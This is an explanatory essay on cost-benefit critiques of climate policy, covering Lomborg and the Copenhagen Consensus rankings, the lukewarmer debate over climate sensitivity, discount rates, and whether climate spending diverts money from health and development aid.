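# Cost-benefit critiques of climate alarmism, from the Copenhagen Consensus to the lukewarmers

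## Who were these critics, and what did they accept about climate change?

Since about 2001, a loose group of economists, writers and a few climate scientists has argued that governments are overreacting to climate change. They accept that the planet is warming and that people are at least part of the cause. But they think warming is a manageable problem, and they call it "alarmism" when politicians and campaigners describe it as a looming catastrophe. They also think many of the resulting policies cost more than the harm they prevent.

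The best known of these critics is Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist who runs the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that ranks ways of spending money on the world's problems. *Climate Change Is Not an Apocalyptic Threat* (Lomborg 2024) opens with a survey in which about 60 per cent of people in rich countries thought unchecked climate change would likely end humanity. Lomborg puts the damage at about 3 per cent of future economic output. Matt Ridley, a British science writer and member of the House of Lords, objected in a Times column when the American politician John Kerry called climate change "perhaps the world's most fearsome weapon of mass destruction".

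Other members of the group reach similar conclusions through different arguments, and evidence that refutes one argument may not affect another. The easiest way to tell these critics apart is to follow the calculation they all rely on and see where each one objects.

### The calculation, and where each critic objects

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's costs and benefits in money, valued at the same date, to see which is larger. The main benefit of cutting emissions is avoiding future damage, so analysts have to estimate how much warming the emissions would cause, what harm that warming would do, and what the future harm is worth today. Economists do this with integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link the economy, emissions, climate and damages to compare policies.

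The amount of warming depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Doubling the gas traps about 3.7 extra watts per square metre, and the planet has to warm by roughly 1°C to radiate that much back to space. Any further warming comes from feedbacks, chiefly from water vapour, a greenhouse gas that increases as the air warms. Ridley (2015) put carbon dioxide's own share at about a third of the predicted warming and called the feedbacks "highly uncertain". His best guess was about one degree of warming this century.

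Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, also argued that climate models had been overpredicting warming for almost thirty years. Nic Lewis, a researcher with no academic post, worked on the statistics behind the sensitivity estimates and argued for lower ones. Judith Curry, an American climate scientist, is usually grouped with them but fits badly, because she doubts how much anyone knows, and that doubt counts against complacency as well as alarm. Curry (2015), in *Lukewarming*, wrote that the existing evidence points towards mild warming, but that the uncertainties are too large to rule out high sensitivity and catastrophic outcomes.

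A damage function turns a given amount of warming into a loss of economic output or welfare. Its shape determines how quickly losses grow as the world warms. If they grow with the square of warming, for instance, 4°C does four times the damage of 2°C. Richard Tol, a Dutch economist at the University of Sussex, and Robert Mendelsohn, an economist at Yale, disputed this part of the calculation, arguing that moderate warming does less harm than most people suppose. In one early estimate, Tol calculated that the first degree of warming would raise world output by 2.3 per cent. Bob Ward, communications director of a climate institute at the LSE, attacks that figure for leaving out extreme weather.

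Most of the damage lies decades or centuries ahead, so the models discount it. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which future costs and benefits are marked down to compare them with present ones. Economists give two main reasons for doing this: money invested now grows, and people in the future will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. The formula is short:

present value = future loss ÷ (1 + rate)^years

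At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year, a loss of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $226,000 today. At 5 per cent, it is worth about $7,600. The lower rate therefore justifies spending about thirty times as much to prevent the same loss.

Together, these pieces give the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To estimate it, a modeller runs the model twice, the second time with a little extra carbon dioxide, discounts the difference in damages and divides by the extra tonnes. In the textbook case, a carbon tax should equal the social cost of carbon. A higher climate sensitivity, a steeper damage function or a lower discount rate raises the estimate.

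A single best estimate can leave out tail risk, the chance of an outcome far worse than the expected one. Suppose, for illustration, that warming has a 95 per cent chance of costing 2 per cent of income and a 5 per cent chance of costing half of it. The average loss is 4.4 per cent, and more than half of that comes from the unlikely case. Many advocates of deep emission cuts therefore treat the cuts as insurance. Jim Manzi, an American software entrepreneur who wrote for the conservative magazine National Review, and Oren Cass, an American policy analyst, objected to basing policy on worst cases.

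Lomborg's main objection is that even a policy that pays for itself has an opportunity cost, meaning the good that the same resources would have done in their best other use. Economists compare projects by their benefit-cost ratio, which is benefits divided by costs. Lomborg claims a ratio of 11 for green energy research, meaning that each dollar spent avoids $11 of climate damage. If he is right, a carbon policy with a ratio of 2 is worth having in isolation but is a poor use of money while the research is underfunded. A panel of economists applied the same reasoning in 2004 when it ranked climate policies last among ways to help the world.

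The critics borrow from one another. Lomborg has used Tol's low damage figures to support his argument about priorities, and Ridley, who mainly disputes the forecasts, also argues that climate policy hurts the poor.

### *The Skeptical Environmentalist* and the Danish case

Lomborg taught statistics at Aarhus University when he wrote the book that made him famous. It came out in Danish in 1998 and in English, as *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, in 2001. It had more than 500 pages and 2,930 notes, and most of it covered subjects other than climate, including food, forests, air pollution and the loss of species. Lomborg argued that the world was doing better on nearly all of them than environmental groups admitted. On climate, he concluded that the huge sums planned for cutting emissions would be badly spent.

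The Economist, the New York Times and the Washington Post ran enthusiastic reviews of the book. In January 2002, Scientific American gave eleven pages to four experts who thought it was bad. One of them, the climatologist Stephen Schneider, criticized the cost-benefit argument in particular. Lomborg had given a range for the possible cost of climate policy but a single figure, $5 trillion, for that of climate change, although the articles he took it from allowed for anything from a net benefit to catastrophic losses. This was a serious fault, because dropping the range removes the tail risk from the calculation.

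Early in 2002, three sets of complainants took the book to the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty, a government body that investigated research misconduct. Their charges included fabricating data and plagiarism. People on both sides have misdescribed the committees' ruling, *Decision regarding complaints against Bjørn Lomborg* (2003), ever since. Under Danish rules, a finding of dishonesty required that the work distort the scientific message and that the author had done this deliberately or through gross negligence. The committees held that the book met the first condition, and so was "objectively" dishonest, if it counted as science at all, which their own members disagreed about. They did not find that the second condition was met, partly because Lomborg had no special expertise in the fields he covered, so they did not find him dishonest. They added that publishing the book was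 clearly contrary to good scientific practice, but they made no finding of fabrication or plagiarism.

The committees relied heavily on the Scientific American reviews and chose not to appoint their own experts. That was a weak basis for such a serious ruling. The Danish science ministry overturned the ruling later that year, on 17 December 2003. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Danish Committee Closes Controversial Case* (2004) lists the grounds, which were mostly legal: the committees had no mandate to rule on good scientific practice, had not adequately documented their conclusions, and may have applied the standards of health science to a work of social science. The ministry did not assess whether the book was right.

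The case went back to the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty, which declined in March 2004 to reopen it. According to their *2003 Annual Report* (2004), a proper investigation with outside experts would take six months to a year or more, which seemed unreasonable when they had found no intent the first time, and re-examining the same material would lead to the same result. No finding of dishonesty against Lomborg therefore stands, but nobody with authority over the case ever ruled that the book was sound.

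### Where the word "lukewarmer" came from

A lukewarmer is someone who accepts that humans are causing warming but expects it to be slow or mild. Some people call themselves lukewarmers and others use the word as an accusation, which is one reason its origin is disputed. Ward, at the LSE, writes that Ridley invented the word and that its purpose is to make denial of climate change seem respectable.

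Ward is wrong about who invented the word. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science at the University of Nottingham, searched a database of English-language news for it and found only 35 separate articles (Nerlich 2015, *Lukewarmers*). In the earliest, from January 2010, the journalist James Delingpole called the blogger Steven Mosher "the spokesperson of the lukewarmer set". Ridley first appears in the results that June, in an interview with New Scientist.

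Bloggers used the word "lukewarmer" well before newspapers did. The online dictionary A Way with Words quotes a blog page of 14 April 2008 in its entry for *lukewarmer*. Readers who commented on Nerlich's post pointed to a 2008 post by the blogger Lucia Liljegren titled "Lukewarmer: New word?", a 2006 use on the blog Climate Audit, and a 2001 website offering "A Lukewarm View of Global Warming". John Daly, one of the first people to put greenhouse scepticism online, ran that website, so Ward's suspicion about the label's ancestry has some basis, though he names the wrong inventor. Ridley did a lot to spread the label. He wrote seven of the more substantial articles that Nerlich found, more than anyone else.

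Mosher gave the most exact definition of a lukewarmer, as someone who would bet that climate sensitivity is below 3°C rather than above it. In the discussion under Curry's post, he added a lower limit of 1.2°C, roughly the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause with no net feedback. This definition describes a view about physics and doesn't specify a policy, and lukewarmers disagree about policy. Thomas Fuller, who wrote a book defending the position, wanted a carbon tax starting at $12 a ton and continued subsidies for wind and solar power. Ridley endorsed, at least "to some degree", a description of lukewarmers as people who regard carbon taxes and renewable energy quotas as futile or more harmful than climate change itself.

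### Between the deniers and Nordhaus

Lukewarmers differ from deniers on the basic science, despite Ward's charge that they are deniers with a more respectable image. One commenter under Nerlich's post listed the beliefs that the word "lukewarmer" was meant to exclude: that carbon dioxide has no net warming effect, that the observed warming is entirely natural, that it is mostly a product of manipulated data, and that the world is more likely to cool over the next century. Ridley wrote that recent warming is "real, mostly man-made and will continue". Michaels accepted the label in a post for the Cato Institute and said that warming is real and "caused in part by people", but that its size and effects are exaggerated.

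"In part" is vague, however, and it is not always clear who belongs to the group. Newspapers have called Richard Lindzen, an American atmospheric physicist, a lukewarmer, but he thinks feedbacks reduce warming instead of amplifying it, which would put him below Mosher's lower limit.

A better objection than Ward's came from the blog And Then There's Physics, whose author pointed out that mild warming already lies within the range given by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Lukewarmers are entitled to think the low end is likely, but on this argument they cannot plan as though the high end had been ruled out, hence the nickname "luckwarmers". Fuller replied that the first steps are the same whether one expects 2°C or 4°C. That is a fair answer from someone who wants a carbon tax now, but it doesn't defend a lukewarmer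 who opposes one.

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who founded the economics of climate change and won a Nobel prize for it in 2018, is on the other side of the group. The critics cite his model constantly. In 2012 a sceptical article in the Wall Street Journal used his research to support fifty more years of growth without greenhouse gas controls. In a reply quoted in Legal Planet's *Debunking the Denialists* (2012), Nordhaus said that waiting is costly and that the most efficient policy is to raise the price of carbon dioxide emissions substantially. Manzi faced a similar accusation of misusing Nordhaus's work and rejected it in National Review, saying he had always made clear that Nordhaus's analysis leads to a carbon tax.

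Both sides can find support in the same results. Econlib's *Niskanen Center Ignores William Nordhaus* quotes three of his totals, each the present value of climate damage plus the cost of policy:

| Policy | Damage plus policy cost |
| --- | --- |
| Do nothing | $22.59 trillion |
| Nordhaus's optimal carbon tax | $19.52 trillion |
| Limit warming to 1.5°C | $37.03 trillion |

In the model, doing nothing is about $3 trillion worse than the tax, which is Nordhaus's case for acting. The critics argue against strict targets because the 1.5°C limit is about $17.5 trillion worse than the tax. Both gaps depend on the model's damage function and discount rate, and steeper damages or a lower rate would make the strict limit look better.

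Some of the critics support a carbon tax, as Nordhaus does. Lomborg, for example, uses Nordhaus's model and recommends a moderate, slowly rising tax that would let the world warm by 3.75°C by the end of the century. Nordhaus treats the carbon price as the central policy, whereas Lomborg thinks it achieves far too little alone and would emphasize a fivefold increase in green research.

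## How did the Copenhagen Consensus come to rank climate policy last?

Lomborg's case for putting research ahead of carbon taxes relies heavily on the Copenhagen Consensus, a series of exercises in which a small panel of economists ranks ways to improve the world. He organized the first one in 2004, when he ran the Danish government's Environmental Assessment Institute, and The Economist co-sponsored it. Policies to cut emissions came last that year and again in 2008. In 2009 a panel compared climate policies only with one another and put carbon taxes in the bottom four places.

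### The question and the panel

The 2004 panel had to say how governments could best use an extra $50 billion to improve global welfare, particularly in developing countries. The organizers picked ten challenges, including climate change, communicable diseases, hunger, civil war and trade barriers. For each challenge, one specialist wrote a paper that proposed several policies and estimated their costs and benefits, and two others wrote critiques of it.

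Eight economists met in Copenhagen for five days in May. Three of them had Nobel prizes, and a fourth, Thomas Schelling of the University of Maryland, won one the following year. They questioned the authors and the critics, then discussed the proposals in private. Each panellist ranked them separately. The official list used the median of the eight rankings, so no single enthusiast or sceptic could move a proposal very far.

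Lomborg wanted only economists on the panel because specialists tend to favour their own subject. According to CNN Money's *Prioritizing the World's To-Do List* (2004), if you ask a malaria expert and a climatologist which problem to tackle first, "blood will spill". Experts provide "a menu without prices", and the economists were there to add the prices.

The panel ranked 17 of the more than thirty proposals and left out most of the others because it knew too little to judge them. The Minneapolis Fed's *Copenhagen Consensus Priority Proposals* (2004) has the full list with the panel's ratings. The top four and the bottom four were:

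| Rank | Proposal | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Control of HIV/AIDS | Very good |
| 2 | Micronutrients for the malnourished | Very good |
| 3 | Trade liberalization | Very good |
| 4 | Control of malaria | Very good |
| 14 | Guest-worker programmes for the unskilled | Bad |
| 15 | "Optimal" carbon tax | Bad |
| 16 | The Kyoto Protocol | Bad |
| 17 | Value-at-risk carbon tax | Bad |

In the Copenhagen Consensus's published results, the panel put the cost of the HIV programme at $27 billion, micronutrients at $12 billion and malaria control at $13 billion, a total of $52 billion. Free trade needed no budget, and the panel had decided to ignore political resistance, so the top four proposals would have used up all the money and left none for those ranked fifth to seventeenth.

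Nancy Stokey, a panellist from the University of Chicago, stressed in her commentary, *Ranking the Opportunities* (2004), that the panel "ranked solutions, not problems". A low rank therefore doesn't mean that the panel thought the problem small. For example, it agreed unanimously that civil wars do enormous damage, but doubted that the proposals for preventing them would work and left those proposals unranked. Climate change had three proposals with detailed estimates, so it got three low places on the list.

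### Cline's three options

William Cline, an economist at the Institute for International Economics in Washington, wrote the climate paper, which is the first chapter of *Global Crises, Global Solutions* (Lomborg 2004). He assessed three policies:

- An "optimal" carbon tax, which every country would levy at the same rate and whose revenue each would keep. A model sets the rate so as to leave people best off over three centuries.
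- The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, under which industrial and former communist countries would cut their emissions to 5 per cent below the 1990 level. Cline assumed that they would then stay there, while developing countries had no limits.
- A value-at-risk carbon tax, which would protect the world in case the climate turned out to be far more sensitive than expected.

All three passed the cost-benefit test in his calculations. The figures below for the value-at-risk tax come from a shorter version of the paper. Lomborg and Cline published that version in a later book, and the environmental magazine Grist excerpted it.

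| Policy | Present cost | Present benefit | Ratio | Warming by 2300, without and with the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal tax | $128 trillion | $271 trillion | 2.1 | 7.3°C, 5.4°C |
| Kyoto Protocol | $94 trillion | $166 trillion | 1.77 | 7.3°C, 6.1°C |
| Value-at-risk tax | $458 trillion | $1,749 trillion | 3.8 | 15°C, 5.9°C |

Kyoto's benefit-cost ratio is for the whole world. The industrial countries would have paid the entire $94 trillion cost and received $55 trillion of the benefits, a ratio of 0.58. Cline thought their resistance to the treaty was understandable.

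These are high ratios for such expensive policies, and most of the explanation is the discount rate. Cline built his from a standard formula:

discount rate = pure time preference + (elasticity × growth in consumption per person)

Pure time preference is a preference for having things sooner just because it is sooner. The elasticity measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Cline set pure time preference at zero, following the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 called such discounting "ethically indefensible". With an elasticity of 1.5 and growth of 1 per cent a year, his discount rate is 1.5 per cent. Nordhaus and his co-author Joseph Boyer used a pure time preference of 3 per cent and an elasticity of 1, which gives a rate of 4 per cent at the same growth. Damage of $100 in 200 years is worth about 4 cents today at 4 per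 cent and about $5 at 1.5 per cent.

Cline used Nordhaus's own model, DICE, so the effect of this choice can be measured. Nordhaus and Boyer's optimal tax for 2055 was $33 per tonne of carbon. When Cline changed only the pure time preference, it rose to $240. His other changes, chiefly a forecast of much higher emissions, raised it to $367. For 2005, he recommended $170, compared with their figure of about $9.

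A serious objection to using such a low rate is that if other investments earn more than 1.5 per cent, society could put the money into those and leave future people rich enough to more than make up for the damage. Cline called this the "Fund for Greenhouse Victims" and thought it implausible. He pointed out that most capital wears out in ten to fifteen years, while the benefits of cutting carbon last for about two centuries, and nobody can commit the generations in between to keep reinvesting the money. This is a good reply to the claim that such a fund would compensate the victims, but a weaker one to the Copenhagen panel's question, because preventing a child's death from malaria is worth doing whether or not anyone reinvests the proceeds.

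Mendelsohn, one of the two critics assigned to the paper, accused Cline of circular reasoning, saying he had chosen a low discount rate because a normal one would make the distant damage look small. He also thought the damage estimates came from older studies that allowed too little for adaptation. Cline answered that economists' habit of using high rates did not justify using them on a problem that lasts for centuries.

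### The option designed as insurance

Banks use value at risk to estimate how much they could lose over a day or a month. A 95 per cent figure is a loss they expect to exceed only one time in twenty. Cline applied the same idea to climate sensitivity. Two climate scientists, Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger, had simulated many alternative temperature histories for the previous 140 years, using sixteen combinations of influences such as greenhouse gases, volcanoes and the sun. They were 90 per cent confident that sensitivity lay between 1.0°C and 9.3°C. That leaves a 5 per cent chance that it is higher than 9.3°C, so Cline reran the model with 9.3°C instead of its usual 2.9°C.

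With no policy, the model now produced 15°C of warming by 2300. The model's damage function, which Cline took from Nordhaus and Boyer, is:

percentage of world output lost = 0.35 × T² − 0.45 × T

Here T is the warming in degrees since 1990. At 6°C the formula gives a loss of about 10 per cent, and at around 15°C about 70 per cent. Cline's figure for 2300 was 68 per cent. Nordhaus and Boyer had not estimated the risk of catastrophe above 6°C, so that figure is mostly extrapolation.

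The model then calculates which emission cuts would leave people best off. With losses on this scale, the best option was an immediate cut of 90 per cent, the largest the model allowed, lasting until late in the twenty-third century. The value-at-risk tax is the carbon price that would bring about those cuts. It starts at $450 per tonne of carbon in 2005 and reaches $1,900 by 2205. By Cline's conversion, the starting rate would add about $1.35 to the price of a gallon of petrol.

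The ratio of 3.8 is what the value-at-risk tax would return if sensitivity were 9.3°C, and Cline thought there was only a 5 per cent chance of its being that high or higher. Valuing the tax as insurance means also counting the much more likely cases in which the disaster doesn't happen. Cline had done this for a strict limit on emissions in a 1992 study, giving half the weight to a central case, three-eighths to a bad one and one-eighth to a mild one, and got a ratio of 1.26. The panel had no such average for the value-at-risk tax.

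Another run in Cline's chapter gives a rough idea of the missing cases. He tested a limit of 4 billion tonnes of carbon a year, somewhat less drastic than the value-at-risk tax, under ordinary climate sensitivity. The limit would cost $420 trillion and bring $435 trillion in benefits, a ratio of 1.04. At his discount rate, then, very deep cuts about break even if the climate is as sensitive as expected, and their benefits far exceed their costs if it proves much more sensitive. That is a respectable case for deep cuts as insurance, but it depends entirely on the discount rate.

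### Why the panel rejected all three

The panel thought that each of the three policies would probably cost more than it was worth, although Cline's paper had found the opposite. In Lomborg and Cline's shorter version, the optimal tax costs more than it is worth if the total discount rate is above about 2.5 per cent, and the value-at-risk tax does if the rate is above about 3 per cent. Several panellists, including Schelling, objected to Cline's rate. Anyone who preferred Nordhaus's 4 per cent would have concluded that neither tax was worth its cost, even if they accepted the rest of the paper.

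The panel also objected to the speed of the cuts. It accepted that "global warming must be addressed" but considered "too abrupt a shift toward lower emissions" needlessly expensive. The value-at-risk tax called for the deepest and most sudden cuts, which probably explains why it ranked below the other two despite having the highest ratio of the three. The panel did not discuss in its published reasons whether the tax was worth having as insurance.

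The panel was more interested in a carbon tax, proposed in one of the two critiques, that would start much lower than Cline's and rise gradually. It did not rank this tax because nobody had presented it in detail. It also urged governments to spend more on research into cheaper ways of cutting emissions. Neither idea appears in the ranking, which is the part people remember, but both are close to what Lomborg himself proposes.

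### The same money, spent badly: 2008

Lomborg repeated the exercise in 2008 with $75 billion to spend over four years. Gary Yohe, an economist at Wesleyan University, wrote the climate paper with Tol and two energy modellers, Richard Richels and Geoffrey Blanford. In *The Challenge of Global Warming* (Yohe, Tol and colleagues 2008), they dismissed the idea of a four-year climate programme and assumed that governments would keep spending the same share of world output, about 0.05 per cent, through the century and beyond. This gave them a budget of $800 billion in present value.

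They then tested what this $800 billion would achieve if governments spent all of it on cutting emissions. In their main version, only rich countries took part, and spending was roughly constant from year to year. Global emissions in 2100 would then be 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 67 billion if nobody did anything. In another version, every country takes part and makes its cuts whenever they are cheapest. With the same budget, emissions in 2100 would fall to 20 billion tonnes.

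The panel based its ranking on the main version, in which emission cuts alone cost more than they were worth. Yohe and his co-authors recommended combining emission cuts with energy research and measures against climate-related disease, a mixture for which they calculated a benefit-cost ratio of 2.7. The panel ranked cuts alone thirtieth and last, cuts combined with research twenty-ninth, and research alone fourteenth. It based the ranking for research alone on work by Chris Green, a McGill University economist who thought energy research might return eleven times its cost, a ratio Lomborg still uses.

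In August 2008, Yohe accused Lomborg in the Guardian of "deliberate distortion of our conclusions". Ten days later, the two men published a joint article there, *It's not about us* (Lomborg and Yohe 2008), withdrawing their comments about each other's motives. They agreed that the paper had found that cutting emissions alone failed the cost-benefit test, which its authors attributed to "faulty design". Any of three changes would have raised the benefits well above the costs: making most of the cuts after 2050, allowing for uncertainty about future emissions, or bringing in China and India sooner.

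Yohe was therefore right that the failure of this one policy was weak evidence about cutting emissions in general, but Lomborg had not misreported the panel's ranking. Yohe and his colleagues had themselves chosen the policy's design, partly to fit the exercise's yearly budget and partly because they doubted that countries would cooperate any better.

Yohe and Lomborg continued to disagree about research. Yohe and his colleagues thought it would be less valuable without a carbon price, because nobody would have a reason to adopt the new technology. Lomborg expected everyone, including China and India, to switch once renewable energy was cheaper than fossil fuels. Yohe's argument is very strong for carbon capture, which always adds to the cost of a power station and has no market if emitting is free. It is weaker for solar power, which can undercut coal without a carbon tax.

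### Climate policies against one another: 2009

A year later, the panel for the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus on Climate* had a budget of up to $250 billion a year for ten years, this time all for reducing the harm from climate change. The five economists considered 21 papers and ranked 15 proposals.

Research into marine cloud whitening, in which ships would spray seawater into the air to make low clouds reflect more sunlight, came first. Energy research was second, research into spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere was third, and research into storing carbon underground was fourth. A carbon tax of $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide in rich countries was twelfth. Global taxes of $0.50, $3 and $68 filled the last three places, with a rating of "very poor".

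This result is hard to reconcile with the 2004 panel's interest in a low tax. The tax of $3 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which ranked fourteenth of fifteen, equals about $11 per tonne of carbon, close to what Nordhaus and Boyer had recommended for 2005. The panel explained that high carbon taxes would be a poor short-term response, which accounts for the rank of the $68 tax. It also wrote that well-designed, gradual cuts could reduce emissions substantially at low cost. Its published reasons don't explain why the two smallest taxes ranked so low.

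The 2009 panel did consider tail risk, however, and advised taking the small chance of very bad outcomes into account when judging emission cuts. It thought climate engineering could be crucial in such a case because it works quickly, though nobody had tested the technology at scale. If cloud whitening worked, it could wait until people knew whether it was needed, whereas emission cuts would have to begin decades earlier.

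### Did the rules decide the result?

Kåre Fog, a Danish biologist who runs a website about Lomborg's errors, said that the 2008 exercise discounted the benefits of cutting emissions at a higher rate than those of any other proposal. He thought this was the obvious reason climate "always" came last. If he is right about the rates, this is a fair criticism of the 2008 exercise.

But unequal discount rates can't explain climate policy's low ranking in 2004, when it had one of the lowest rates. Cline used about 1.5 per cent, whereas the malnutrition paper used 3 and 5 per cent. Climate policy would have looked worse if everyone had used 3 per cent, because the optimal carbon tax would have failed the cost-benefit test and the value-at-risk tax would have broken even.

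The Australian economist John Quiggin thought Lomborg had chosen the panel to get the answer he wanted. In *Copenhagen review* (Quiggin 2005), he described the members as generally to the right of their profession and, where they had stated a view, opposed to Kyoto. He listed other Nobel laureates who had done far more work on development, such as Amartya Sen and Joseph Stiglitz, and noted that those on his list who had commented on climate change supported policies like Kyoto. He also repeated a complaint from Columbia University economist Jeffrey Sachs that the panel had only five days to review 32 proposals.

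Lomborg replied that the project needed experts in setting economic priorities. That answers critics who wanted climatologists on the panel, but not Quiggin, who wanted different economists. The panel did include Jagdish Bhagwati and Justin Yifu Lin, who had both worked extensively on development, and Quiggin himself thought the panellists had been serious and fair-minded. But the later exercises do little to answer his objection, because Lomborg kept inviting the same people. Four of the five economists on the 2009 panel had also sat on the 2004 panel, so their agreement with the earlier result is weak evidence that other economists would have reached it.

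Quiggin also complained that climate policy got a tougher examination than its competitors. Cline's paper had two critics, Mendelsohn and Alan Manne, who were both vigorous opponents of Kyoto, and the debate was acrimonious. On most of the other subjects, the critics differed from the authors only in emphasis, so the panel may have trusted those papers too much. But Quiggin conceded in a comment that Cline "didn't really play by Lomborg's rules", since he used such a low discount rate over such a long period. Cline was an odd choice if Lomborg wanted a weak advocate for cutting emissions.

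Mendelsohn suspected a different kind of unfairness. He thought Cline's proposals were so far outside the mainstream that the panel could only reject them, and he worried, as The Economist reported in 2005, that climate change "was set up to fail". Schelling similarly said that he would have ranked a more modest proposal higher than the drastic one the panel considered, so he thought it misleading to put climate change at the bottom of a list of priorities. His account carries some weight because he did not champion Kyoto. According to Quiggin, Schelling was the first to argue that money for climate policy would do more good as development aid.

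The 2009 exercise comes closest to testing Schelling's explanation, but only partly supports it. Schelling was on that panel too, and this time it considered modest taxes, which finished near the bottom. But they were ranked against other climate policies, several of them cheap research programmes. Nobody has shown where a low, rising tax would have ranked in 2004, when the alternatives included guest-worker programmes and basic health services.

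Sachs's more basic objection was that $50 billion was far too little. He wrote in Nature that it was a tiny fraction of the world's income and so favoured small, specific schemes over large projects. Lomborg thought the amount realistic, given how often governments break their promises of aid. *The Copenhagen conundrum* (Mainelli, 2006) reports that Lomborg also argued that the size of the budget hardly matters, because with more money one would go further down the list.

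Ranking proposals within a fixed budget works for bed nets, which a government can buy in any quantity, but not for climate policy. Even Kyoto, the cheapest of Cline's options, would have cost nearly 1,900 times the budget, so the panel was ranking something it could not have bought. The 2008 climate proposal was designed to fit the budget, and that design was one reason it failed. A larger budget might not have changed the outcome, though. In 2009 the panel had $2.5 trillion over ten years, and the proposals it rated good or very good would have used less than half of each year's money, yet the panel still put carbon taxes at the bottom.

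By 2012, the organizers had stopped ranking emission cuts against other ways of helping the world. In a remark Curry quoted in her blog post *Copenhagen Consensus 2012* (2012), Tol explained that cutting emissions "is not comparable to the other projects. The scale is different."

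## Does climate policy take money from better causes?

Emission cuts dropped out of the Copenhagen rankings after 2008, but Lomborg went on arguing that the money would do more good elsewhere. The argument needs three premises:

1. The resources for improving the world are limited.
2. Some health and development measures do far more good per dollar than climate policy does.
3. Money that isn't spent on climate could go to those measures.

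Few people who work on aid dispute that resources are limited. Charley Ward's *Beyond the Trillions* (2026) looked at estimates that developing countries need about $500 billion a year more in official finance to meet their climate and development goals. A typical low-income country's share would exceed 20 per cent of its economy, and Ward concluded that transfers of this size are unrealistic. Lomborg also has good evidence that health measures do more good per dollar than emission cuts, but much less evidence that money saved on climate policy would be spent on them.

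### Twelve policies for $35 billion a year

In *Best Things First* (2023), Lomborg picked twelve policies for the poorer half of the world, about 4.1 billion people. Specialist economists wrote a paper on each, and the Gates Foundation paid for the project. The academic version is Lomborg (2023), *Save 4.2 Million Lives and Generate $1.1 Trillion in Economic Benefits*, which gives these yearly averages for 2023 to 2030:

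| Policy | Cost per year | Lives saved per year | Benefit-cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online government procurement | $76 million | not estimated | 125 |
| Child immunization | $1.7 billion | 0.5 million | 101 |
| Freer trade | $1.7 billion | not estimated | 95 |
| Care for mothers and newborns | $4.9 billion | 1.4 million | 87 |
| Better teaching | $9.8 billion | not estimated | 65 |
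| Malaria nets | $1.1 billion | 0.2 million | 48 |
| Tuberculosis treatment | $6.2 billion | 0.6 million | 46 |
| Agricultural research | $5.5 billion | not estimated | 33 |
| Chronic diseases | $4.4 billion | 1.5 million | 23 |
| Secure land ownership | $1.8 billion | not estimated | 21 |
| Skilled migration | $2.8 billion | not estimated | 20 |
| Child and maternal nutrition | $1.4 billion | about 18,000 | 18 |

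The total cost is $41 billion a year. About $6 billion of that is people's time, such as the hours mothers spend taking children to be vaccinated, so about $35 billion would be needed in cash. The average ratio of benefits to costs, weighted by cost, is 52.

Many of the measures are simple. One teaching scheme gives teachers lesson plans, workshops and text messages. It costs less than $8 per pupil per year and produces almost an extra year of learning.

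Trade and migration are different, because their costs fall mainly on workers who lose out to imports and on people who move, and a donor can't buy more of either the way it buys bed nets. Leaving both out barely changes the average, which stays at about 52.

About half of the $2.1 trillion in yearly benefits comes from valuing the 4.2 million lives saved at roughly $240,000 each. Lomborg chose the policies because their benefit-cost ratios looked likely to exceed 15, and such a list tends to include some estimates that are too high by chance. But the ratios could be several times too high and still exceed those of most climate policies. Even Cline's value-at-risk tax reached only 3.8.

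The twelve papers use a discount rate of 8 per cent, which Lomborg based on expected growth and the rates that governments outside the rich world use. At that rate, a loss of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $450 today, so hardly any climate policy could pass a cost-benefit test. A lower rate would also raise the benefit-cost ratios of the twelve policies, because their costs come before or alongside their benefits.

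Green energy research, Lomborg's own favourite climate policy, would miss the cut-off of 15 even at the ratio of 11 he claims for it.

The whole list would also cost little compared with what the world spends on clean energy. The Copenhagen Consensus Center points out that the twelve policies would take just 3 per cent of "our climate spending", which it puts at more than $1.1 trillion. That makes it look absurd not to fund them, but it also means that moving 3 per cent would pay for them all. The twelve policies give no reason to cut the other 97 per cent. To argue for that, Lomborg would need a much longer list of good projects, or a separate argument that the climate spending isn't worth its cost.

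### Whose money is it?

No one controls a single pot of climate spending that could be redirected to other causes. A reviewer for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, found it unclear who was supposed to pay for the policies in *Best Things First*, and concluded that Lomborg mostly meant governments and philanthropists who give aid. Most spending on clean energy comes from other sources. *On the Gates climate memo*, written for The Climate Brink by Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at Berkeley Earth, put the world total for 2024 at more than $2 trillion. Nearly all of it came from middle- and high-income countries building power stations and transmission lines at home, or buying electric cars and heat pumps.

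What happens to the money when a climate policy ends depends on the kind of policy.

The third premise holds for aid when a donor's budget is fixed, because a grant for a solar farm then leaves less for vaccines.

A carbon tax raises money. If a country taxes carbon dioxide at $40 a tonne and its emissions fall from 500 million tonnes a year to 400 million, the government collects $16 billion a year. The cuts cost about $2 billion, because they range from nearly free to $40 a tonne and average about $20. Abolishing the tax would save the economy that $2 billion, before counting any climate damage, but the treasury would lose $16 billion, almost half the cost of Lomborg's list.

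A regulation that requires cleaner cars or boilers costs the government little. Firms and households pay for it, and they keep the money if the government repeals it. Rich countries gave 0.26 per cent of their national income in aid in 2025. If firms and households saved $1 billion from a repeal and gave the same share, aid would rise by $2.6 million.

Subsidies for clean energy at home are public money, so a finance minister could in principle send the money abroad. Hausfather thought the savings would much more likely go to other domestic priorities.

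Lomborg could answer that opportunity cost is about what the same resources could do, whatever politicians would actually do with them. This is a fair account of the concept, and the argument is good advice for anyone who can spend a budget on either cause. But it's a poor reason for a voter to oppose a rule on boilers, because the voter isn't choosing between the rule and a vaccination programme. If the government won't pay for vaccines with or without the rule, climate policy isn't the reason children go without them.

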